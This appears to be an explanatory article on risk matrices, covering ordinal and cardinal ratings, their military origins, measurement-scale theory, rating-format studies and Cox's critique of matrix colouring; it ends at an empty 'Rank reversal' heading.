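# Ordinal and cardinal ratings in risk matrices

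## Risk matrices, and the difference between ordering and measuring

A risk matrix is a table for sorting risks by how likely they are and how much harm they would do. One side lists levels of likelihood, such as "remote" or "frequent", and the other lists levels of severity, such as "marginal" or "catastrophic". To rate a risk, a person picks one level on each side and reads the priority from the cell where the two meet. Designers usually colour the cells red, yellow and green so that a manager can review many risks quickly.

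Each of the two levels is an ordinal rating, which gives an order but not the distance between levels. The alternative is a cardinal estimate, a quantity whose differences or ratios have meaning, such as a 2% probability or 500 deaths. Ordinal ratings are easy to collect, because an expert who is reluctant to name a probability will often agree to say "unlikely". The dispute is about the drawbacks of using these ratings to rank risks and decide which to deal with first.

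### Origin and spread

The risk matrix grew out of American military safety work. An early forerunner, the Naval Ordnance Laboratory's *Mathematical Evaluations for Controlling Hazards* (1971), gave a formula for combining several factors into a risk score, which safety staff could use to decide what to fix first. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) contained ordered scales for severity and probability, but its section on risk assessment had no table. It suggested, as an example method, numbering the levels, combining the numbers mathematically and ranking hazards by the result. The 1984 revision added a five-by-four table.

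Moseman (2024), in *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, searched the historical literature for the origins of the risk matrix and found no testing and no mathematical foundation. He describes the matrix as a Likert scale, the graded-answer scale common in opinion surveys, that moved into engineering. His findings don't establish whether matrices work, but they do suggest that matrices spread without anyone having checked.

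Risk matrices are widely used in process safety, the field concerned with fires, explosions and toxic leaks at industrial plants, according to Baybutt's *Guidelines for designing risk matrices* (2018). Aviation also uses them, as do companies that keep risk registers, which are running lists of what could go wrong. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs prints one on a hazard form. *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation*, the New Zealand government's advice for its agencies on Digital.govt.nz, calls five-by-five a common format but tells agencies that have approved quantitative methods to use those instead. Some organisations now rate risks from artificial intelligence on the same kind of scale.

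### How a matrix works

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), known as MIL-STD-882C, has four levels of severity. "Catastrophic" means death, loss of the system or severe environmental damage. "Critical" covers severe injury or illness and major damage, "marginal" covers minor injury or illness and minor damage, and "negligible" covers anything less. Likelihood has five levels, from "frequent" to "improbable". The table below shows the first of the standard's sample matrices, with its example probabilities written as odds.

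| Likelihood | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): above 1 in 10 | 1A unacceptable | 2A unacceptable | 3A unacceptable | 4A acceptable with review |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1B unacceptable | 2B unacceptable | 3B undesirable | 4B acceptable with review |
| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1C unacceptable | 2C undesirable | 3C undesirable | 4C acceptable without review |
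| Remote (D): 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1D undesirable | 2D undesirable | 3D acceptable with review | 4D acceptable without review |
| Improbable (E): below 1 in 1,000,000 | 1E acceptable with review | 2E acceptable with review | 3E acceptable with review | 4E acceptable without review |

Suppose a fuel line on a military truck could crack and start a fire that kills the driver, and engineers put the chance at 1 in 5,000 over the truck's life. The severity is catastrophic and the likelihood remote, so the hazard goes in cell 1D. That makes it "undesirable", and the office buying the truck must decide whether to accept it. Suppose also that a hatch on the same model will pinch someone's fingers on one truck in three. This hazard is marginal but frequent, so it goes in cell 3A and is "unacceptable".

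The matrix therefore ranks the pinched fingers above the fatal fire. That may be the right order, since there would be roughly 1,700 pinched hands for every death. But whoever filled in the matrix made that trade-off before anyone rated the truck, and made it for every pair of hazards that would ever fall in those two cells.

The standard's second sample matrix, which comes straight after the first, shows how much judgement goes into the cells. It numbers the twenty cells from 1 (worst) to 20, and the Department of Defense admits it assigned the numbers "somewhat arbitrarily". Three cells fall into a less urgent group than in the first matrix, including the hatch's cell, which goes from unacceptable to undesirable. A third sample matrix sets out who may accept a risk that remains after the designers have done what they can. It marks eight cells HIGH (only the service's top acquisition executive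 may accept the risk), five MEDIUM and seven LOW. The fuel line and the hatch are both HIGH in this matrix.

The standard also allows for cases where nobody can judge the likelihood well. Early in a design, according to the Department, engineers generally cannot give a hazard a numerical probability, and ranking by severity alone is usually enough. For software, the standard drops likelihood from the first assessment because most programs are written for one application and have no failure history. The table instead combines severity with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

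### Bands and anchors

A level's band is the range of numerical values it covers. In the table above, the band for "occasional" runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a tenfold range, while the band for "remote" is a thousandfold range. Many matrices have no numerical bands. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns of Risk Assessment*, note that some matrices in aerospace and nuclear power define their rows and columns by numbers, whereas many in workplace safety rely on words.

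An anchor is the description or number that tells a rater what a level means. Digital.govt.nz says organisations must write one for every level, because "high, medium or low" alone gives raters too little guidance and doesn't show readers of the report why a risk got its rating. Some words make poor anchors because people interpret them differently. Jensen and Hansen had students place common risk terms on a scale from 0 to 100, and kept the 84 booklets that showed serious effort and an understanding of the English. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, was 31 points for "almost incredible".

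An anchor for likelihood must also specify what the likelihood refers to. In MIL-STD-882C, an "occasional" hazard is likely to occur at some time in the life of a single item and will occur several times across a fleet. Two raters who agree about the fuel line could still choose different rows if one is thinking of a single truck and the other of a fleet of ten thousand.

### Expected harm

People who want numbers usually want them in order to calculate expected harm: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. Take a warehouse that in any year has a 4% chance of a small fire injuring two people and a 0.5% chance of a large fire injuring forty. Its expected harm is

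(0.04 × 2) + (0.005 × 40) = 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 injuries a year.

The large fire is eight times rarer than the small one and still contributes more than twice as much to the total.

Each entry in a matrix has only one likelihood and one severity, so the rater has to decide which fire to enter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses fire as its example of this difficulty, because the consequences can range from no harm to multiple deaths. Under MIL-STD-882C, raters judge severity by the worst credible mishap, but likelihood is the chance that the hazard arises at all. A rater could therefore pair the forty injuries of the large fire with the 4.5% chance of any fire, which gives a risk of 1.8 injuries a year, more than six times the true figure. Splitting the warehouse into two entries avoids the problem, but it makes the list longer and leaves the warehouse without a single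 rating.

### Four kinds of scale

Psychologists have long debated whether it makes sense to do arithmetic with ratings. In the 1930s, a British committee spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its members still disagreed at the end. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines which calculations make sense. He described four scales, ordered so that each allows all the calculations the previous one does and adds more.

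| Scale | What one can establish | Everyday example | Changes that leave the scale intact | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap of labels | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | More or less | Finishing places in a race | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
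| Ratio | Equal ratios | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation (spread relative to the mean) |

The fourth column gives the test of whether a calculation suits a scale. The result must mean the same thing after any change that the scale permits. If one length is twice another in inches, it is also twice the other in centimetres. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

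This test applies to risk matrices when their designers attach numbers to the levels. Ordered levels with scores or numerical bands form a semi-quantitative scale, and it is common to multiply the likelihood score by the severity score. Suppose higher numbers mean worse, and one hazard has likelihood 4 and severity 2 while another has likelihood 2 and severity 3. The products are 8 and 6, so the first hazard ranks higher. Now renumber the severity levels from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 5, 10. This preserves their order, which is all an ordinal scale contains. Yet the products are now 8 and 10, so the second hazard ranks higher only because the numerals changed.

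Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the numbers are placeholders for class labels, and nobody would think of multiplying the words "high risk" and "moderate impact". Jensen and Hansen also reject adding or multiplying such ranks. They worry most about severity, where the step up to a death is far larger than the steps between lesser injuries. They describe how a designer named Pons tried to fix this by scoring seven severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 to stretch the top of the scale. In 1993 the Department of Defense warned of a narrower problem, that products produce ties, since 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 all make 12, and that the ties hide information needed for setting priorities. A five-by-five matrix scored this way has 25 cells but only 14 different scores.

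### How strictly the rules bind

Many statisticians never accepted Stevens's rules as a list of forbidden calculations. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that the type of a scale depends on the question someone asks and on what else they know. Their best example is a raffle at a statisticians' reception, where guests received tickets numbered in order of arrival and number 126 won. People read the winning number in three ways, all of them correct. One guest compared it with her own ticket, treating it as a label. She then remarked that the room did not seem to hold 126 people, treating it as a count. One of the two statisticians, who held ticket 56, treated it as a rank and concluded that he had come too early.

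They also point out that some ordinary data, such as percentages, do not fit the four types. This matters because Krisper lists probability as a ratio scale. That works well enough for small probabilities, since 2% is twice 1%, but probabilities stop at 100%, so no probability is twice 60%.

They argue mainly on practical grounds that researchers have broken the rules for decades and obtained useful results, and that an outright ban would discard information whenever a scale's steps are not quite equal. Stevens himself had conceded much of this. He granted that averaging ordinal data is often useful, and said that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

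Even with that concession, semi-quantitative risk scores remain open to criticism. Velleman and Wilkinson still want analysts to check, once they have a conclusion, whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale it requires. In MIL-STD-882C, the example bands for "probable" and "occasional" each span a factor of ten, and the band for "remote" spans a factor of a thousand. Anyone who numbers those levels 4, 3 and 2 and multiplies the numbers is treating very unequal steps as equal.

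## The case for ordinal ratings: they are easier to give

Most defenders of ordinal ratings accept that a level holds less detail than a good number, but they argue that good numbers are scarce. An expert who has never seen a kind of accident may have no basis for choosing between a probability of 1% and 4%, yet may be quite sure that it is less likely than some other kind. Asking only for the order collects what the expert knows without making the expert invent a number. This argument has several versions, and not all of them support the kind of rating that a risk matrix needs.

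### Comparing, ranking and choosing a level

Three tasks produce ordinal ratings. In paired comparison, a rater picks the more likely or more severe of two risks. In ranking, the rater puts a whole list of risks in order. A matrix requires the rater to take the risks one at a time and choose a level for each, such as "remote".

Choosing a level for each risk takes far fewer judgments than ranking the risks by comparing them in pairs. A register of 24 risks needs 24 choices per scale, or 48 for likelihood and severity together. The same register contains 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. A rater doesn't have to compare them all, because putting A above B and B above C implies that A is above C. But the 24 risks can be ordered in about 6.2 × 10²³ ways, and in the worst case each comparison rules out no more than half of the orders still possible. Since 79 halvings are just too few (2⁷⁹ is about 6.0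 × 10²³), any method that always finds the full order will sometimes need at least 80 comparisons.

Levels are easy to give partly because they leave some risks tied. If a team spreads 24 risks over five levels, at least one level will hold five or more. A rater also has to compare each risk with their own idea of what a term like "remote" means, and keep that idea the same from the first risk to the last.

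### How many levels people can tell apart

Choosing a level for one risk at a time is a form of what psychologists call absolute judgement, which means identifying a thing with nothing beside it for comparison. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments on absolute judgement of simple sensations. In one, listeners heard one tone at a time and named it by number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three and rarely did with four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenters added, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. The limit was about five for loudness and about four for the saltiness of water. It was highest for the position of a pointer on a line, at 10 to 15. The average over all the sensations was about 6.5 classes.

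In one of the pointer experiments, some observers could describe the pointer's position with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that the experimenters showed. The two groups' answers contained almost the same amount of information about where the pointer was. If risk ratings work the same way, a rater who answers "37" may be distinguishing no more finely than one who answers "fairly low", and the scale with fewer steps loses very little information.

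That assumption is doubtful. A tone is a simple stimulus that listeners judge by ear in a moment, whereas an engineer with failure records can arrive at 1 in 5,000 by counting and dividing. Training may matter too. Miller mentioned that people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, but said he could not explain why. He also declined to build a theory on the repeated appearance of the number seven, which he suspected was a coincidence.

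*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) compared scales with different numbers of levels, using ordinary opinions. In the study, 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, rated the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone rated the same five aspects, such as promptness, on eleven scales. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 levels, and the other asked for a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of the people repeated the ratings, which showed how well they agreed with their own earlier ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). People also rated the scales themselves from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for seven of the eleven scales.

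| Number of levels | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier rating | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Easy to use | 79 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 74 |
| Quick to use | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 71 |
| Let me express my feelings adequately | 18 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 69 | 76 | 79 |

People found the 101-point scale the hardest and slowest to use, but they still gave it 74 for ease and the highest mark for expressing what they felt. The scales with two to four levels were generally the least reliable, and Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten. They think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified, although these were not significantly less reliable than any longer scale. On this evidence, the four severity levels in the Department of Defense's 1993 standard are too few.

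None of this shows that the ratings were right. A diner who gives a restaurant the same mark for "promptness of service" twice has no hidden fact to get wrong, but a risk has a real size, and a rater can give it the same wrong rating every time.

### Comparing two things against scoring one

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that people's scores can be less useful than their direct comparisons, even though anyone who has two scores can see which is larger. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to score or compare. In one task, the scorers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while the others saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons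 by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

The table gives their revised results, from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). The last two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
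|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

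Comparing led to fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, probably because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. The advantage was modest, exceeding four percentage points only for the circles and the piano notes. For city distances, the 2014 version reported 46% errors among scorers, but the revision reported 20%.

Workers who compared items finished sooner than those who scored them, but they saw the items in pairs and so gave half as many answers. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) confirm this for the taglines, where each worker made five comparisons among ten taglines. Each comparison therefore took about 50 seconds, against 34 seconds per score. For the search results, the figures are about 10 and 9 seconds. Five comparisons also aren't enough to rank ten taglines, which can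 take 22 or more. At 50 seconds each, 22 comparisons would take over 18 minutes, while the scorers finished in under six. So the experiments support the claim that a comparison is more accurate than a pair of scores, but they don't show that a full ranking is quicker to obtain.

Accuracy per answer is also not the whole story, because a comparison contains less information than a score. Someone who learns that A beats B doesn't learn by how much. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower error makes up for this. They assumed that each item has a true value and that every answer contains random noise, with variance *c* for scores and *o* for comparisons. With *d* items and *n* answers, spread evenly, the best method of combining scores has a worst-case squared error per item of

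*d* × *c* / *n*.

For comparisons, they could prove only that the matching figure lies between two bounds, each a constant times *d* × *o* / *n*. The factor *d* / *n* appears in the results for both methods and cancels out, so the choice between comparing and scoring depends on the noise and on how far apart the items' true values are, not on the number of items or answers. Scoring is better if its noise is low enough compared with the noise in comparisons.

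The constants define "low enough" only very loosely. Even in the most favourable case, the upper bound guarantees that comparing wins only if the variance in scores is more than 80 times the variance in comparisons. The lower bound guarantees that scoring wins only if the variance in scores is less than one five-thousandth of the variance in comparisons. Nearly every realistic case falls in between, so the practical advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers. Crowd workers can do this with distances between cities, but people who rate rare accidents usually have no such items.

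For three of the tasks, the researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time and checked the results against the truth. Comparing gave a better order than scoring in all three. When they also checked the sizes of the estimates, comparing did better for distances and piano notes, but scoring did very slightly better for spelling mistakes, the task where the two error rates were closest. That fits the theory, but the difference for spelling was well within the uncertainty.

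Raters who fill in a matrix judge one risk at a time. Choosing "occasional" for a risk is closer to scoring it than to making the comparisons these workers made, though there are fewer possible answers. The best experimental evidence for ordinal judgement therefore favours asking experts which of two risks is larger, which is not how raters fill in a matrix.

### Putting vague knowledge into words

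One advantage of levels over scores is that people are comfortable with the words. Juanchich and Sirota review the research in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* In a study by Erev and Cohen (1990), four basketball experts predicted a series of events in whatever terms they liked. Three used words for nearly all their predictions and the fourth used mostly numbers. Twenty-one ordinary fans did the same task and made about two thirds of their predictions in words. When Brun and Teigen (1988) asked 66 Norwegian family physicians how they would tell a patient the chances that a flu vaccine would work, 50 preferred words.

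The usual explanation is that words suit what the speaker knows. An expert who has a feel for a risk but no data can say "unlikely", which covers a range without a sharp edge, whereas "12%" would suggest a precision that the expert doesn't have. Words can also convey an attitude, such as whether the listener ought to worry. A less flattering explanation is that words protect the speaker from blame, because nobody can prove "unlikely" wrong. Erev and Cohen tested a version of this by giving some listeners money to bet on the experts' predictions, which should have made the experts more afraid of blame, but the experts did not use words any more than before.

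However, Erev and Cohen, and later Wallsten and colleagues (1993), found that people prefer to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. If a risk register uses words because they are easier for the person rating the risks, the manager who reads it gets the format that readers tend to like less. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues also point out in *Verbal probabilities* that readers interpret the same words in different ways.

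The preference also depends on the kind of uncertainty people face. In Juanchich and Sirota's experiments, participants mostly used words when they were unsure because of gaps in their own knowledge, and numbers when the uncertainty came from a known distribution of outcomes. This difference shrank greatly when the researchers made both kinds of uncertainty equally precise. People seem to dislike claiming precision they don't have. This fits an earlier study by Du and colleagues (2013), in which most people chose a vague number, such as "a likelihood of 30%–40%", over a vague phrase, such as "possible".

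This weakens the case for levels considerably. Many of the experts who refuse to name a probability might agree to name a range.

### Harms without a common unit

Everyone agrees that a number for likelihood exists in principle, but defenders of ordinal ratings can deny that one exists for severity. A fire may cause burns, a data breach may cause lasting anxiety, and a faulty credit check may cause a family to lose its home. People may agree on which of these harms is worst and still have no unit for measuring how much worse it is.

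*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to harms caused by artificial intelligence. It argues that the people who label incidents can reliably rank a minor inconvenience below a financial loss and a financial loss below bodily harm, but would disagree about whether the two steps are equally large. An ordinal scale requires only the ranking. The paper also argues that when databases do give numbers, they are often arbitrary, and it cites a finding that curators of one incident database frequently rated the same incident differently.

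This is a good argument against false precision, but it has two limits. First, the order holds only for typical cases. Most people would rather have a bruise than lose their life savings, so raters have to rank particular outcomes rather than whole kinds of harm. Second, trade-offs remain even without a unit. Suppose a financial loss is ten times as likely as an injury. Knowing that the injury is worse doesn't settle which risk to deal with first, but a matrix that puts one in a red cell and the other in a yellow cell still gives one priority.

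*AI Harmonics* also shows how hard it is to use only the information an order contains. Vei and colleagues used 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository, in which experts had recorded what kind of harm occurred and who suffered it. They ranked nine groups of people by severity, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9), and presented this order as an illustration that users can change. Each kind of harm then got a score, called AIH, that is higher when the harm falls on groups near the top of that order. The severity ranks therefore apply to the groups, and nobody ranked psychological harm against physical harm, although that comparison motivated the method.

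They define AIH as the area under a curve, but the formula simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / 9.

Political and economic harms scored highest, with an AIH of 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2. Financial and business harms scored lowest, with an AIH of 0.51, or an average rank of about 5.1.

Vei and colleagues stress that the severity numbers don't matter, since changing the general public's value from 9 to 10 leaves every score unchanged. The scores stay the same only because the formula replaces each number a user enters with the group's rank. Averaging those ranks treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which is the assumption they set out to avoid. Averaged ranks therefore fail Stevens's test, that a result must survive any renumbering that keeps the order. Suppose one kind of harm falls half on users (6) and half on the general public (9), while another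 falls entirely on government (8). The averages are 7.5 and 8, so the second kind ranks as worse. If harm to the general public is much graver than the rest and gets a 20, the order of the groups is unchanged, but the averages become 13 and 8, so the first kind ranks as worse.

An order alone supports some comparisons of averages. If one kind of harm has at least as large a share of its cases at or above every level as another kind has, its average will be at least as high, whatever numbers one picks that keep the order. Vei and colleagues don't apply this check. They swap neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, and find that the ranking of harms barely changes. But these swaps keep the steps between groups equal, which is the questionable assumption. A more revealing test allows the groups to be in any order. Political and economic harms could then score anything from 0.13 to 0.86.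 Their actual score is almost the maximum, so they lead the table largely because government and the general public are at the top of the severity order.

### Discussion and triage

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends the matrix with triage, rather than accuracy, as its main goal. In his view, it is a first sorting that decides which risks get a closer look. Talbot runs risk workshops and promotes a risk assessment software platform that he helped to build. He argues that an organisation with more risks than it can study closely needs to know which ones are urgent. A risk in the top ten will get attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. Managers should then consider costs and benefits in a separate step, when they choose what to do about the risk.

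He also thinks that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. His example is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, where a member of staff might slip and suffer a minor injury. The assessors first call this "unlikely", but the incident reports show that it has happened more than seven times in ten years, so they raise it to "possible". They also notice that an injury would lead to an internal inquiry, which raises the severity by one level. The overall rating goes from "very low" to "low". That changes almost nothing, and calling a plumber would be cheap in any case, but the assessors have learned something about the pipe.

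The example is hypothetical, and a team that had to estimate the number of slips per year would have opened the same incident reports. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, complains that researchers have hardly studied benefits such as better discussion. The complaint is fair, but it also means he has little evidence for those benefits. He notes that many highly successful organisations use matrices, but this is weak evidence unless we know how many unsuccessful ones do too.

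His practical advice is more useful. He considers 20 risks workable on a five-by-five matrix and 200 hopeless, and says that lists of several hundred usually shrink to between 30 and 50 once someone merges the overlapping entries. He insists that each risk statement name the source, the event, the asset and the consequence. "Terrorism" is too broad because it covers many risks. He expects independent teams to reach similar, if not identical, ratings when the statements are precise and the levels are well defined. He offers no test of this prediction, though it could be tested.

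He is not always careful with his own scores either. In 2017 he added the likelihood and severity levels and wrongly wrote that multiplying them would give the same priorities. Adding ranks a risk with levels 5 and 1 above one with levels 2 and 3 (6 against 5), but multiplying ranks it below (5 against 6). By 2023 he was telling readers not to multiply levels at all.

### When raters use the same scale differently

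Talbot hopes for similar ratings, but a level is easy to choose partly because each rater decides what it means. This weakens the argument that ordinal ratings are easier to give. Two engineers can easily both call a risk "moderate" and still disagree about it if one saves "high" for disasters and the other uses it every week.

Paired comparison and ranking avoid most of this problem. A strict rater is strict about both risks in a pair, so the strictness cancels out. For this reason, many researchers who collect scores from several people trust only the order of each person's scores. On that view, asking for numbers has no advantage over asking for a ranking.

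Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that scores can be more informative than rankings even when reviewers use the same scale very differently. They assumed only that each reviewer gives higher scores to better items. The scales could otherwise differ in any way, even if an opponent chose them to cause as much confusion as possible. In the simplest case, two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so someone who has only rankings can do no better than toss a coin to decide which item is better.

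The scores still help. Suppose item A is better than item B, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.4 and 0.1, while a lenient one would give them 0.9 and 0.6. If the strict reviewer gets A and the lenient one gets B, B scores higher by 0.2. If they swap items, A scores higher by 0.8. Always choosing the item with the higher score is right half the time, the same as the coin. But the gap is larger when the better item has the higher score, and this is true for every pair of scales that meets the assumption. So Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher score with a probability that starts at one half and grows with the gap. One of the formulas they suggest picks A about 57% of the time in this example.

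The result matters more in principle than in practice. The method always beats a coin flip, but its advantage can be tiny when the two possible gaps are nearly equal. It also needs reviewers whose scores follow the true order of the items. Wang and Shah concede that people who answer quickly, as on crowd-work sites, may not score this consistently, and that they often find rankings easier and faster to give. Risk levels also break the condition, because a rater with five levels must often give two unequal risks the same level. A team that uses levels therefore still has the problem of differing scales, but lacks the fine gaps between scores that Wang and Shah use to get around it.

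## The case against risk matrices: lost detail and reversed rankings

A risk matrix combines a ranking by likelihood and a ranking by severity into a single ranking. If one risk is both likelier and more severe than another, it is the larger risk however likelihood and severity are measured. But when one risk is likelier and the other is more severe, deciding which is larger requires knowing how much likelier and how much more severe, and ordinal ratings don't include that information.

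### How many pairs order alone can settle

Take a five-by-five grid whose levels have an order but no numerical bands. Suppose that risks fall on each level equally often and that a risk's likelihood has no connection with its severity. Now draw two risks at random. They have the same likelihood level with probability 1/5, so the first has the higher level with probability 2/5, half of what is left. The same is true of severity. The first risk is therefore higher on both scales with probability 2/5 × 2/5, and so is the second, which gives

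2 × (2/5)² = 8/25 = 32%.

In another 32% of pairs, one risk is more likely and the other more severe. In 4%, both risks are in the same cell. In the remaining 32%, the risks share a level on one scale and differ on the other. The ranking of these last pairs isn't certain either, because each level covers a range. For example, two risks can both be "unlikely" when one has a 4% chance of costing $2 million and the other a 2% chance of costing $3 million. The second is more severe, but its expected harm is $60,000, compared with $80,000 for the first.

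Adding levels helps only a little. With *m* levels on each scale, order alone is enough to rank (*m* − 1)² / 2*m*² of the pairs, which is 40.5% for ten levels and always less than half. Assigning numerical bands to the levels helps more. If the five levels cover equal fifths of a scale from 0 to 1, comparing the smallest possible product of likelihood and severity in one cell with the largest possible product in another ranks 54% of pairs.

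### Cox's three conditions

Most managers look at the colours of a matrix rather than at the levels of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined how well the colours can reflect the size of a risk, meaning its likelihood multiplied by its severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He set three conditions for a good matrix, and Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains what follows from them.

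The first condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It doesn't restrict the yellow cells, but it still rules out many matrices.

One consequence is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If severity runs across the page and likelihood runs up it, risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a more severe risk must be less likely to have the same size. The edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across any edge it meets. Risks just above the curve on the green side are then larger than risks just below it on the red side. For example, the cell with likelihood 0.4–0.6 and severity 0.6–0.8 might be green, and the next cell to the right, with severity 0.8–1, might be red. A risk with likelihood 0.58 and severity 0.78 would then be green with a size of 0.45, while a risk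 with likelihood 0.42 and severity 0.82 would be red with a size of only 0.34.

It also follows that if the bottom left cell is green, no cell in the lowest row or the leftmost column can be red. Likelihoods in the lowest row go down to zero, so every cell in it contains some risks whose size is almost zero. A risk with severity 0.9 and likelihood 0.01 has a size of 0.009, while the green corner cell contains risks as large as 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.036. The same argument works for the leftmost column with severity and likelihood swapped. *Risk matrices* (Pickering and Cowley, 2010) gives the example of a person struck by a meteorite. The outcome is catastrophic, so many matrices rate the risk above "low" although its likelihood is negligible. A designer could avoid the restriction on red cells by starting the lowest band above zero, but the matrix could not then rate rarer risks.

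Cox's second condition, betweenness, requires that a small increase in likelihood and severity not take a risk straight from green to red. It therefore rules out a red cell touching a green one at a corner, which weak consistency allows. The Department of Defense's third sample matrix, which Krisper reprints, breaks the condition at three corners. For example, it rates a "frequent" and "marginal" hazard HIGH but rates a hazard one step lower on each scale ("probable" and "negligible") LOW. Slightly raising the estimates of both likelihood and severity could move a hazard near that corner from LOW to HIGH.

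The third condition, consistent colouring, is that risks of the same size should get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, again because the curves cross the cells, so Cox applied it only to red and green. A cell is red if its risks are as large as those in other red cells and none is as small as a risk in a green cell. The rule for green is the reverse. Yellow is for cells that lie between red and green or overlap with both.

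Together, the conditions make the whole leftmost column and lowest row green. The second column and second row can't contain red, because a red cell there would share an edge with a green one. Very little choice remains. With three colours and equal bands, there is only one way to colour a three-by-three matrix and one way to colour a four-by-four. There are two for a five-by-five, and Krisper prints this one:

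| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | green | green | yellow | red | red |
| 0.6–0.8 | green | green | yellow | yellow | red |
| 0.4–0.6 | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | green | green | green | green | green |
| 0–0.2 | green | green | green | green | green |

Few safety managers would accept this matrix. A 35% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is green.

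### Ties and range compression

Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%. Pickering and Cowley give the calculation for the matrix above, which has 3 red cells, 5 yellow and 17 green. It assumes that risks are spread evenly and independently over the grid, and it counts a pair as settled only if one risk is red and the other green:

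3/25 × 17/25 = 0.082.

This is the probability that the first risk drawn is red and the second green. A pair drawn in the opposite order is just as easy to rank, so the share of pairs with one red and one green risk is twice as large, about 16%. That is still half the 32% that could be ranked from the order of the levels alone.

Pickering and Cowley are too harsh when they conclude that, over 90% of the time, the matrix can't correctly rank two risks. In 12 of the 17 green cells, no risk is larger than even the smallest risk in a yellow cell, so the matrix always ranks those pairs correctly too. In total, it ranks at least 35.5% of pairs correctly. It gives both risks the same colour in 51.7% of pairs and usually ranks the other 12.8% correctly. Ties are therefore a much bigger problem than errors when risks are spread evenly.

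Risk matrices often give the same rating to risks of very different size, a problem Cox calls range compression. In the Department of Defense's 1993 standard, a hazard that kills someone on 1 truck in 1,100 and one that does so on 1 truck in 900,000 are both "catastrophic" and "remote", so they get the same priority although the first is more than 800 times as likely.

Range compression also makes ratings depend on how finely a team divides its risks. Suppose an accident has severity 0.9 and likelihood 0.85, which makes it red in the table above. If five causes account for it equally, a team could list each cause as its own risk with likelihood 0.17. All five entries would be green, although their sizes add up to that of the original. The underlying problem is that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one, which the international standard on risk assessment techniques lists as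 a limitation.

Krisper adds that a matrix hides how sure the rater was. One expert may think a probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, while another has good data showing it is about 3%. If both choose "occasional", the matrix shows neither the first expert's doubt nor the second expert's precision.

### Rank reversal

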